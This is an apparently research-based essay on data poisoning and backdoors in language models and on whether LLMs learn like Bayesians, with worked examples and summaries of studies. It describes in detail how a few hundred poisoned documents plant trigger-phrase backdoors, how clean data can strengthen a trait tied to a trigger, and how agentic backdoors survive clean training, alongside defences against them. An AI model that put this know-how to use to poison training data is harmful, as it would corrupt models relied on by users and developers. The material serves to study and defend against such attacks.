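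The choice of distance also matters, because a change that is tiny in total variation can still reduce the probability of the actual data to zero. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) traces the brittleness to this effect and shows that a different distance between likelihoods restores stability. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) bounds how far the posterior can move when the prior changes, for priors that meet certain restrictions. However, Cvetković and Lie (2025) proved in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* that posteriors generally become more sensitive to changes in the prior or the likelihood as they become more concentrated.

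Owhadi and Scovel's later argument, in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2016), does not rely on notches. They start from Schwartz's theorem, which requires some prior probability near the truth but allows the amount to be as small as we like. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.6. One learner is certain that it is 0.55, while another gives 0.55 almost all her probability but reserves one part in a million for 0.6. Their priors are only 0.000001 apart in total variation. After about 2,700 flips the second learner typically considers the two values equally likely, and with more flips she becomes certain of 0.6, while the first learner remains certain of 0.55. The condition that lets a learner find the truth therefore also lets a tiny change in her prior determine whether she finds it. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in an update also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, conclude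 that consistency and robustness are "to some degree, antagonistic requirements".

In the comments below that update, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that a Bayesian can avoid priors that exclude a serious candidate for the truth. Owhadi and Scovel agreed, but only when the model is correct and the parameter has a limited range, as a coin's bias does. A uniform prior on that bias puts a tenth of its probability within 0.05 of 0.6, so removing all of it would not be a small change. If the parameter can be any number, every prior gives some regions almost no probability, which a tiny change can reduce to zero.

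They also think that robustness fails, even for sensible priors, when the model is wrong. A hostile curator creates this problem, because a model that assumes honest records is wrong as soon as some are false. If the false records look unusual, giving a small prior probability to contamination can change what the learner believes. For coin flips this makes little difference, because a stream with 52.5% heads fits an honest coin of bias 0.525 exactly as well as it fits a fair coin with planted heads.

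### Poison and the quality of language models

Poisoned text can also worsen a large language model's predictions of ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how this damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text with artificial conversations inserted. In each conversation, the user's message contained the same unusual character ten times, and the reply was either gibberish or French text. They compared each model with one of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of clean text.

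They measured perplexity on clean text, the exponential of a model's average log loss per token, so lower is better. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C × εᵃ, where ε is the contamination share. Both C and the exponent a changed during training and with model size, and the exponent was generally not a whole number.

That is surprising, because a theory that assumes the loss varies smoothly predicts an exponent of 2. In the fair coin example, a share ε of planted heads moves the learner's forecast from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε/2. Her log loss on honest flips is lowest at 0.5 and almost flat nearby, so the extra loss is proportional to the square of the shift and equals about ε²/2. A planted share of 5% adds 0.00125 per flip, and 10% adds four times as much. Halder and colleagues proved that the extra loss also grows with the square of ε for any model whose loss depends smoothly on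 its parameters and on ε, provided that clean training has reached a well-defined minimum.

The exponent matters most when the contamination share is small. If a developer removes nine-tenths of the poisoned data, the damage falls by a factor of 100 under a square law, but only by a factor of about 32 with an exponent of 1.5.

Halder and colleagues attribute fractional exponents to the importance of rare examples. In their explanation, a learner caps the influence of extreme examples at some level τ. A low cap discards useful information from rare clean examples, while a high cap gives poison more influence. In one version of their model, the cap causes an error of about 1/τ and the poison an error of about ετ. The best τ is 1/√ε, which makes both errors about √ε. The extra loss is the square of the total error, so it is proportional to ε instead of ε².

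This calculation assumes plenty of data about every feature the model has to learn. If each feature appears in only a few examples, one poisoned example can completely spoil a feature because there is too little clean data to outweigh it. The extra loss in the same model is then proportional to √ε, so small contamination shares do even more damage.

The link to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training early has the same effect as the cap, because the model has not yet learned the features that take longest. Their supporting measurements come from one model of 168 million parameters. Stopping early can also add damage proportional to ε. They argue that this cannot explain the exponents in their stronger models, but over a narrow range of contamination shares, a mixture of proportional and squared damage can look much like a fractional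 power. The experiments also measure only average quality on clean text, which could stay high in a model that had learned a specific falsehood.

### Discounting outliers

One defence is to use a likelihood that allows for occasional extreme values. Suppose honest measurements follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a curator replaces 5% of them with the value 100. A learner who assumes a normal distribution estimates the centre at about 5. If she instead assumes a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme values more probable, each false value has little influence and her estimate is off by only about 0.0015.

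A curator who knows about this defence will choose less conspicuous values. The most damaging values are about one unit above the learner's estimate, and they move the estimate by about 0.08. No method can guarantee an error much smaller than that. Two such bell curves with centres 0.13 apart have a total variation distance of 0.053, so a curator who controls 5% of the data can make data from one indistinguishable from data from the other. Any estimate is then at least 0.066 from the centre of one of them.

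When the data are measurements, discounting outliers keeps the damage close to the unavoidable minimum. It doesn't help with coin flips, because a planted head looks exactly like a genuine one.

### Coarsened posteriors

Another approach is to limit how certain the learner can become. An ordinary Bayesian updates on how probable each hypothesis makes the exact data she received. A learner who uses a coarsened posterior instead updates on how probable each hypothesis makes data close to what she received, which allows for some corruption. A common approximation raises the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), so that n records count as at most α records, however large n is.

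For the coin with planted heads, a learner might set α to 400. After a million records, her posterior is still centred on 0.525, but its standard deviation is 0.025 instead of 0.0005, so the truth is one standard deviation from the centre instead of 50. The interval within two standard deviations of the centre runs from 0.475 to 0.575, the same range she would need if a curator could choose which 5% of the records to overwrite.

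The method does not correct her estimate, and she has to choose α by judging how much corruption is likely. Even when the data are clean, it keeps her posterior from narrowing beyond this point. Owhadi and Scovel describe the same trade-off, in which coarsening a problem can make conclusions robust, but with some loss of consistency.

### Separate partitions and a vote

A third defence gives each prediction a certificate, which is a number of changes to the training data that provably cannot alter that prediction. The learner divides the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote among the models. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's content, so inserting or deleting one record affects only one model.

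Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for "yes". An attacker has to reverse at least 200 votes to produce a tie. Each insertion or deletion of a record affects at most one model, so 199 of them cannot change the answer. Replacing a record means deleting one and inserting another, which can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 99 replacements. It holds regardless of what the attacker writes or how much he knows.

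The guarantee covers only a small, fixed number of inserted or deleted records. Even a unanimous vote among 1,000 models withstands at most 499 such changes, or about 0.05% of a million records. To withstand 50,000 changes, or 5%, the learner would need more than 100,000 models, each trained on fewer than ten records. This method would severely burden the developer of a large language model, who would have to train many separate models, each on a small part of the text.

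Hanneke and colleagues' learner for yes-or-no questions also provides certificates, which guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if some of the training examples were changed, but not that it is correct. The number of changes a certificate covers does grow with the size of the dataset. If some rule on the learner's list is always right, the certificate covers changes to roughly a share η of the examples for all but a fraction of about dη of the questions.

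Carreau and colleagues note that a simpler precaution, removing duplicates, would stop an attacker from copying records, but it would also discard genuine repeats and would not prevent deletions, which are much harder to detect. According to Naveiro and colleagues, existing Bayesian defences that explicitly model the attacker deal with inputs manipulated at prediction time, and statisticians have yet to extend them to poisoned training data.

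## Why a fixed number of documents can be enough

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and found that extra clean data gave almost no protection against poisoned documents. If the damage depended only on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who can publish 250 web pages would matter less each time the developer doubled the rest of the data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and ran every combination with three random seeds.

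In this attack, a trigger phrase makes a model write gibberish. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's text, where a rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

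The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training. Halfway through, every model had processed about half of its poisoned documents, but the largest had processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger still had a similar effect on both, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

In another experiment, the researchers resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

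The same was true of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

### Placement and later clean training

The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made little difference to how quickly it learned a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took copies of the *Pythia* model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. With the same step size, all three had a strong backdoor after four such batches. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive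 updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly.

Placement mattered more in fine-tuning. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout the data. Placing a hundred or more at the end also worked well if the step size stayed constant. Poisoned examples at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed weakened their effect. Yet 20 examples could plant a backdoor when placed at the beginning but not when placed at the end, and the researchers could not explain why.

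Training on clean data after the attack slowly weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia model, the attack's success declined over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they could not identify a pattern. In the Llama model, about 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

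These experiments cover a narrow range of behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching for pretraining because they could measure both during training. Neither involves a false belief or a multi-step plan, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

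### How much evidence a rare rule needs

A Bayesian calculation illustrates why the amount of clean data might not matter. Suppose a learner considers two rules about text. Under the ordinary rule, a certain odd phrase has no special effect. The exception rule is the same except that gibberish tends to follow the phrase. The learner gives the exception rule a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

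Both rules give the same probability to any document without the phrase. Such a document therefore multiplies her odds by exactly 1, and so do a trillion of them. Only documents that contain the phrase can change her mind. Evidence of one nat raises the natural logarithm of the odds by 1, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To reach even odds on the exception rule, she needs

ln(2⁴⁰) = 40 × 0.693 = 27.7 nats.

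If each poisoned document supplies half a nat of evidence, the exception rule reaches even odds after 56 documents. After 100, the odds in its favor are nearly 5 billion to one. The number of documents needed to reach even odds is ln(1/prior) divided by the evidence per document, and the size of the clean corpus does not appear in this formula.

This fits the earlier results on contamination. Poisoned text may be only 0.00016% of the whole corpus, but it is 100% of the text that contains the phrase. If the learner treats text with the phrase as a separate case, the relevant share is 100%.

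The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the prior that a neural network in effect gives to such a rule, or the evidence it gets from one document. The calculation also doesn't explain why models of very different sizes should need about the same number of documents, since their priors could differ. And SGD has features with no counterpart in Bayes' rule, such as step size. When Souly and colleagues reduced the step size for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

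Clean data can still have an indirect effect by making the learner more sceptical of exceptions in general. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior over the share of phrases that have a special effect, and sees m phrases that all behave normally. Her probability that the next phrase is an exception is 1/(m + 2), so the evidence needed to persuade her grows like ln m. If she sees 20 times as many phrases, she needs about ln 20 = 3.0 more nats of evidence, or six more documents if each provides half a nat.

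The number needed would then be only nearly constant. For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues fitted formulas in which it grows even more slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By these formulas, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed by only three to five. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

### Agreement on common inputs only

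Suppose two learners read the same corpus, but one also reads the 250 poisoned documents. If the phrase occurs in one ordinary document in a billion, their forecasts for the next ordinary document differ by at most about a billionth in total variation. But when they are given the phrase and asked to predict what comes next, they disagree almost completely.

Convergence on common inputs does not imply convergence on rare ones. In general, if two forecasts are a distance d apart and one of them gives an event probability p, they can differ by up to 2d/p after conditioning on that event. Suppose d is one in a million. For an input that turns up once in 100 documents, the conditional forecasts are at most 0.0002 apart. For one that turns up once in a billion, the bound is far above 1, so it doesn't limit how much they can differ. The merging theorems weight each future event by its probability,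 but anyone using a language model can deliberately type a rare phrase.

Ordinary tests miss the difference for the same reason. A poisoned *Pythia* model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. The loss of general quality that Halder and colleagues measured depends on the poisoned share, so it probably wouldn't reveal the poisoning at such small shares.

Models can also disagree on rare inputs when nobody has attacked them. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs, each with a different random seed, for each size of *Pythia* model studied, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measured the average KL divergence between the runs' predictions for the next token. The runs ended in fairly close agreement when the next token was common, but further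 apart than they had begun when it was rare, even though every run's predictions had kept improving.

Untrained models agree before learning anything because they all give nearly the same probability to every token, which makes the comparison with the start of training less striking. The sample was also small, at 4,662 tokens. Later in training, the larger models moved back towards each other faster than the smaller ones did, so scale may reduce this kind of disagreement, but it would not remove a difference that comes from the data.

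### What a smaller share costs an attacker

The evidence count leaves out how a network learns to recognise a trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied this in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, using a single-neuron model that they could solve exactly. The neuron has to separate two classes of points. An attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, shifts them a distance α in some trigger direction, and gives them the other class's label. The question is how large α must be for the attack to succeed.

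Suppose first that the neuron can respond only in proportion to a point's position. Training on the poisoned points then gives it a sensitivity to the trigger direction proportional to πα. A test point with the trigger lies a distance α in that direction, so the trigger changes the output by about πα². To keep this change constant as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

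A neuron that learns features can also respond to the square of the distance along the trigger direction. Training gives this squared feature a weight proportional to πα², and a test point with the trigger has a squared distance of α². The trigger's effect is therefore roughly proportional to πα⁴, and α has to grow only in proportion to π^(−1/4) to keep that effect constant as π falls. If the attacker's share π falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times stronger without feature learning but only 3.2 times stronger with it. In simulations based on images of handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and α equal to 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. Neither attack changed accuracy on clean inputs much.

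Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but their theory does not fully explain it. In the theory, if the count stays fixed while the corpus grows 20-fold, the trigger has to become about twice as strong because the poisoned share falls 20-fold. Souly and colleagues did not have to strengthen their trigger. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it does not include the number of poisoned examples. It further assumes that the neuron's feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature too, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

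A larger poisoned share does not always help the attacker. In a related model, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) found that increasing the share can strengthen the response to a weak trigger but weaken the response to a strong one.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

In the Bayesian illustration, clean documents without the phrase neither help nor hinder the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean documents can help the attacker. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data even when the trait isn't visible.

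After training on these 5,000 lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then trained it on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written without the German instruction in response to prompts with other names or no name. After this training, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

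The extra training time does not explain this. When the researchers trained the model on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps, it still gave no German replies. Even training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German replies. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, German replies peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and disappeared when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned.

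Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small image classifier. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then read 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, this rate rose to 60.5%. When they instead added the same number of images of other digits, it fell to 6.2%.

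Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could explain the German. They model the choice with ridge regression, which gives each feature a weight but penalises large weights. This is equivalent to a Bayesian calculation with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The task involves the whole format of the prompt and reply, while the trigger is a single name. A small weight on the task can therefore explain the German, and the penalty favours that explanation. Ordinary questions don't involve the number task, so no German appears. Clean lists show the task without the German, which makes the name the better explanation.

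In this model, the fraction of the trait that appears in ordinary questions with the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)],

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The penalty acts like a extra examples of the task without the trait and c extra examples of the trigger without it, much as the numbers in a beta prior act like earlier coin flips. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

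| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (q) | Fraction of the trait (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The experiments broadly agree. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones for the trait to appear.

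The formula has acknowledged gaps. A different model learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, although the formula gives at most 3% in that case. The optimiser also mattered, since plain SGD never produced the effect in the German experiment. Apart from the image classifier, all the experiments fine-tuned two small language models, so they don't show what happens in pretraining.

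The evidence count can include this effect by adding a third rule, under which the trait goes with the whole task. Suppose this task rule has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, while the trigger rule still has 2⁻⁴⁰. Poisoned examples raise the odds on both equally, so the task rule stays about a million times more probable however many there are. Each clean example of the task is evidence against the task rule but not against the trigger rule. If each provides half a nat of evidence, 28 clean examples make the two rules about equally probable. In pretraining, the rest of the corpus may already provide this contrast, which would explain why Souly and colleagues did not have to add it.

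### Where the count alone does not decide

Two studies from 2026 tested more complex behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out actions on a computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it often did from about 1,000. Success did not vary consistently with the share of data that was poisoned. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples is important, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

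Clean data did affect which inputs produced the behaviour. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 agents that had learned the behaviour showed it on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Clarke and colleagues' explanation would predict this, because clean examples tie the behaviour to the trigger.

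Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data instead and then gave each model three further stages of clean training. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the unwanted action. With 250 documents, the final success rate was zero at all three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and one type of trigger, the results were uneven:

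| Parameters | Poisoned share | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the share predicts this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and results in the main experiments varied a lot between seeds, so the peak in the middle may be chance. But 250 documents failed at every size, which suggests that the number that was enough for gibberish is not enough for complex actions that have to survive later training.

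With a larger dose of poison (0.1% of the corpus) and a different type of trigger, the backdoor did survive clean training. Its average success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the trigger used in the table, the rate was between 10% and 14% after all three stages. Developers therefore can't rely on clean later training to remove a backdoor.

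Experiments on memorisation, by contrast, suggest that a text's share of the training data matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, models with 8 billion parameters generally memorised a text less well when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. A smaller model given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end.

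A Bayesian learner like the one in the illustration would not forget, so the Bayesian account leaves out something about how networks train. The contrast may also arise because ordinary text resembles the inserted passages and biographies, so clean data affect how a model continues them, whereas clean data don't show what should follow an invented phrase. The fixed model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed size and found similar success.

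### Which clean data would help

In the illustration, 250 poisoned documents supply 125 nats of evidence for the exception rule, 97 more than it needs to reach even odds. Adding documents without the phrase would not reduce this surplus, so the only useful clean documents are those that contain it. If each of these supplies half a nat against the rule, 195 of them would bring the odds back to even.

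The nearest experimental evidence comes from Souly and colleagues. They took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to answer in German after a trigger, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor sharply, and at least 100 brought its success rate below 30%. Similar training with 2,000 examples reduced the success rate almost to zero in the Pythia model. The examples addressed the unwanted behaviour rather than the trigger, so they worked without anyone having to identify the trigger phrase, though the researchers did have to know which behaviour to correct.

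A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour has a harder problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and no corpus can cover them all. The voting scheme described earlier works without this knowledge, but it would need at least 501 separately trained models to withstand 250 inserted documents, even if the models' vote were unanimous.

The prospects are better when the rare context is a real subject, such as a small village or an uncommon drug. A developer can look for subjects on which nearly all the text comes from one source and add independent accounts.

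## How far large language models learn as Bayesians do

A large language model learns in two ways. During training, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes lasting changes to the model's weights. After training, the model can also pick up a pattern from the text in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. A model could resemble a Bayesian in one kind of learning but not the other.

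### Training as a draw from a posterior

The strongest claim about the weights is that SGD finds each possible function with about the probability that a Bayesian posterior assigns it. A network with random weights computes some function, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The share of random settings that compute a given function can serve as its prior probability. Suppose one setting in 1,000 computes function A, one in a million computes function B, and no other function fits the training data. Bayes' rule gives every function that doesn't fit a probability of zero, so A gets a posterior probability of 99.9%.

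Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD finds functions in proportion to their Bayesian posterior probabilities. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same yes-or-no task, each from a different random start, and stopped each copy once it classified every training example correctly. They identified each function by its answers on a set of test inputs and counted how often it appeared. To estimate each function's posterior probability, they used Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

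The two probabilities correlated closely for several types of network, several variants of SGD, and data including images and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up so much of the space of possible weights, rather than because of anything special about SGD. The smaller differences that remained depended on batch size and the variant of SGD.

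Theory gives some reasons to expect a looser match. SGD looks for a single set of weights with low error, as the tutorial *MCMC* (2025) points out, whereas a method designed to sample from a posterior adds random noise to every step. SGD is also noisy because it uses small batches. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this noise would produce posterior samples if it had the right strength and were the same in every direction and at every setting of the weights. Real networks don't generally meet these conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes the more limited claim that SGD with a suitable constant step size approximates a posterior around one optimum.

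The one-parameter network that estimates a coin's bias p shows what "suitable" involves. With step size s, its estimate keeps varying around p, with variance p(1 − p) × s/(2 − s). A Bayesian's posterior after n flips has variance of about p(1 − p)/n. The two are equal if s = 2/(n + 1), so a step size of 0.01 gives the spread of a posterior based on 199 flips. The network would appear just as uncertain after a million flips, because its spread depends on the step size and not on the amount of data, while a Bayesian's posterior would keep narrowing.

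Nobody can train a large language model 10,000 times to repeat Mingard and colleagues' comparison. Language models also never reach zero error, because most text has more than one reasonable continuation. Even a perfect sampler would differ from a Bayesian, who averages the forecasts of all her hypotheses. If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, she gives heads a probability of 0.5, while a single sample gives 0.4 or 0.6.

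A single network may still do some averaging internally. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats a trained network as a mixture of two predictors, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that generalises to new tasks. On this account, training shifts weight between them according to how well each fits the data and how complex it is, and the network's response to a prompt is the weighted average of their predictions. Training would then resemble Bayesian updating over two hypotheses.

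### How much changes with the random seed

A Bayesian's prior and data completely determine her posterior, but a network's final state also depends on a random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five *Pythia* model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same text, but the seed changed the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

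Average accuracy was nearly the same in every run of a given size, except for two runs of the largest model in which the training error spiked. The individual answers differed much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 from early in training until the end. On a test with four equally common answers, this would mean two runs chose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from questions that such small models can only guess at.

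The broad course of learning varied less. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found that early in training, literary text did relatively more to move the models towards their final weights, while scientific and technical text did more later. This pattern held across the seeds examined, except in one of the two runs with error spikes.

Two networks with the same design and training text can give different answers if their random seeds differ. This is consistent with the claim that SGD samples from a posterior, since two draws from a broad posterior should differ. But the merging theorems leave out this source of disagreement, so any comparison between models from different curators needs seed variation as its baseline.

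### Hypotheses that training may never reach

A large network can represent an enormous number of functions, but it may give some of them very little prior probability. Mingard and colleagues found posterior probabilities that differed by hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the training data. If a function starts 10¹⁰⁰ times less probable than a rival, it needs about 230 nats of evidence to become equally probable. A large corpus can supply that much if enough of it helps distinguish the two functions.

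Sampling can't distinguish a very small prior probability from zero. A function with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear among a million trained networks. Schwartz's condition of KL support depends on this distinction, because no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

SGD can also fail to reach a function that a Bayesian with the same network would learn. Consider a network with one weight, w, whose output for an input x is wx if that is positive and zero otherwise. Most modern networks contain many units of roughly this kind. The training data pair positive numbers with their doubles, so w = 2 fits perfectly. If w starts below zero, every output is zero and stays zero when w changes slightly, so the error has no slope and SGD never moves w. A Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero would settle on w = 2, but SGD fails from half of all random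 starts.

Large networks have so many units that some nearly always respond, which makes a complete failure like this unlikely. But Mingard and colleagues discarded any run that failed to fit its training data, so their comparison omits the clearest cases of functions that SGD could not reach.

A network's design can rule out hypotheses altogether. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to forecast coin flips. When they removed the part that encodes each flip's position, the forecasts no longer depended on the order of the flips. This is ideal for independent flips, but such a network can never learn that heads and tails alternate, because it in effect gives patterns that depend on order a prior probability of zero.

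Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested networks on artificial tasks whose correct posterior is known and whose answers a network cannot memorise. Matching the posterior depended on whether a network's design supported the operations the task needed, such as adding up evidence or retrieving a stored hypothesis by its content.

### The martingale test

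Learning within a prompt is easier to test, because researchers can compare a model's forecasts before and after it sees each example. One test uses the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian's expected future forecast equals her present one. If she expected to become more confident, she should already be more confident.

Suppose a learner with a uniform prior has seen six heads in eight flips. Her forecast for heads is 7/10. The next flip will raise it to 8/11 or lower it to 7/11, and by her own probabilities the average is

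0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7.

Researchers can test whether a language model learns as a Bayesian does by showing it some coin flips and having it generate more. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the model's forecast, averaged over many continuations, should not change.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on models up to GPT-4. After seeing 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. More models failed when they generated 100. Nearly all clearly failed with measurements drawn from a bell curve. As the number of real flips grew, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and one Llama 2 model shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They warn against using such models to fill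 in missing patients in a drug trial, because the prediction for a patient could depend on whether the model fills in that patient first or last.

Long continuations are a harsh test because they give a model more chances to lose track of the task. If the chance is 1% at each step, the model will have lost track in 63% of continuations by the hundredth step. Falck and colleagues kept their continuations fairly short for this reason.

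*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a model can ignore the order of its examples and still fail the test. For example, a forecaster who looks only at the numbers of heads and tails might start with a 0.5 probability of heads, move to 0.9 after one head, and stay at 0.5 after one tail. Her expected forecast after one flip is 0.7, so she should not have started at 0.5. Passing the test also doesn't show that a model learns anything, since a forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes.

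Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. On a test of common sense, the model's accuracy after stabilising was 50%, compared with 78% when the researchers asked once in the usual way. Starting each sequence with five of the model's ordinary answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Further training reduced the drift even more, but less drift did not always mean better-calibrated probabilities.

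### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's initial belief predicts which way its reasoning will shift that belief. They gave six models forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and research papers to accept or reject. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported each claim.

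The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the initial belief. For a Bayesian it should be zero. A score of 0.1 means that if a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, the first belief moves 0.05 further upwards than the second, on average, at each step of reasoning. When one model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. On forecasting questions, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions.

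This is good evidence that the models' written positions tend to harden, but weaker evidence about Bayesian updating. A model that opens tentatively and ends with a firm conclusion will score above zero even if its underlying probabilities never changed. Also, the martingale property holds only under the learner's own probabilities. If an overly cautious Bayesian gives 60% to events that happen 90% of the time, real evidence will usually push her further in the direction she already leaned.

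### What the violations cost

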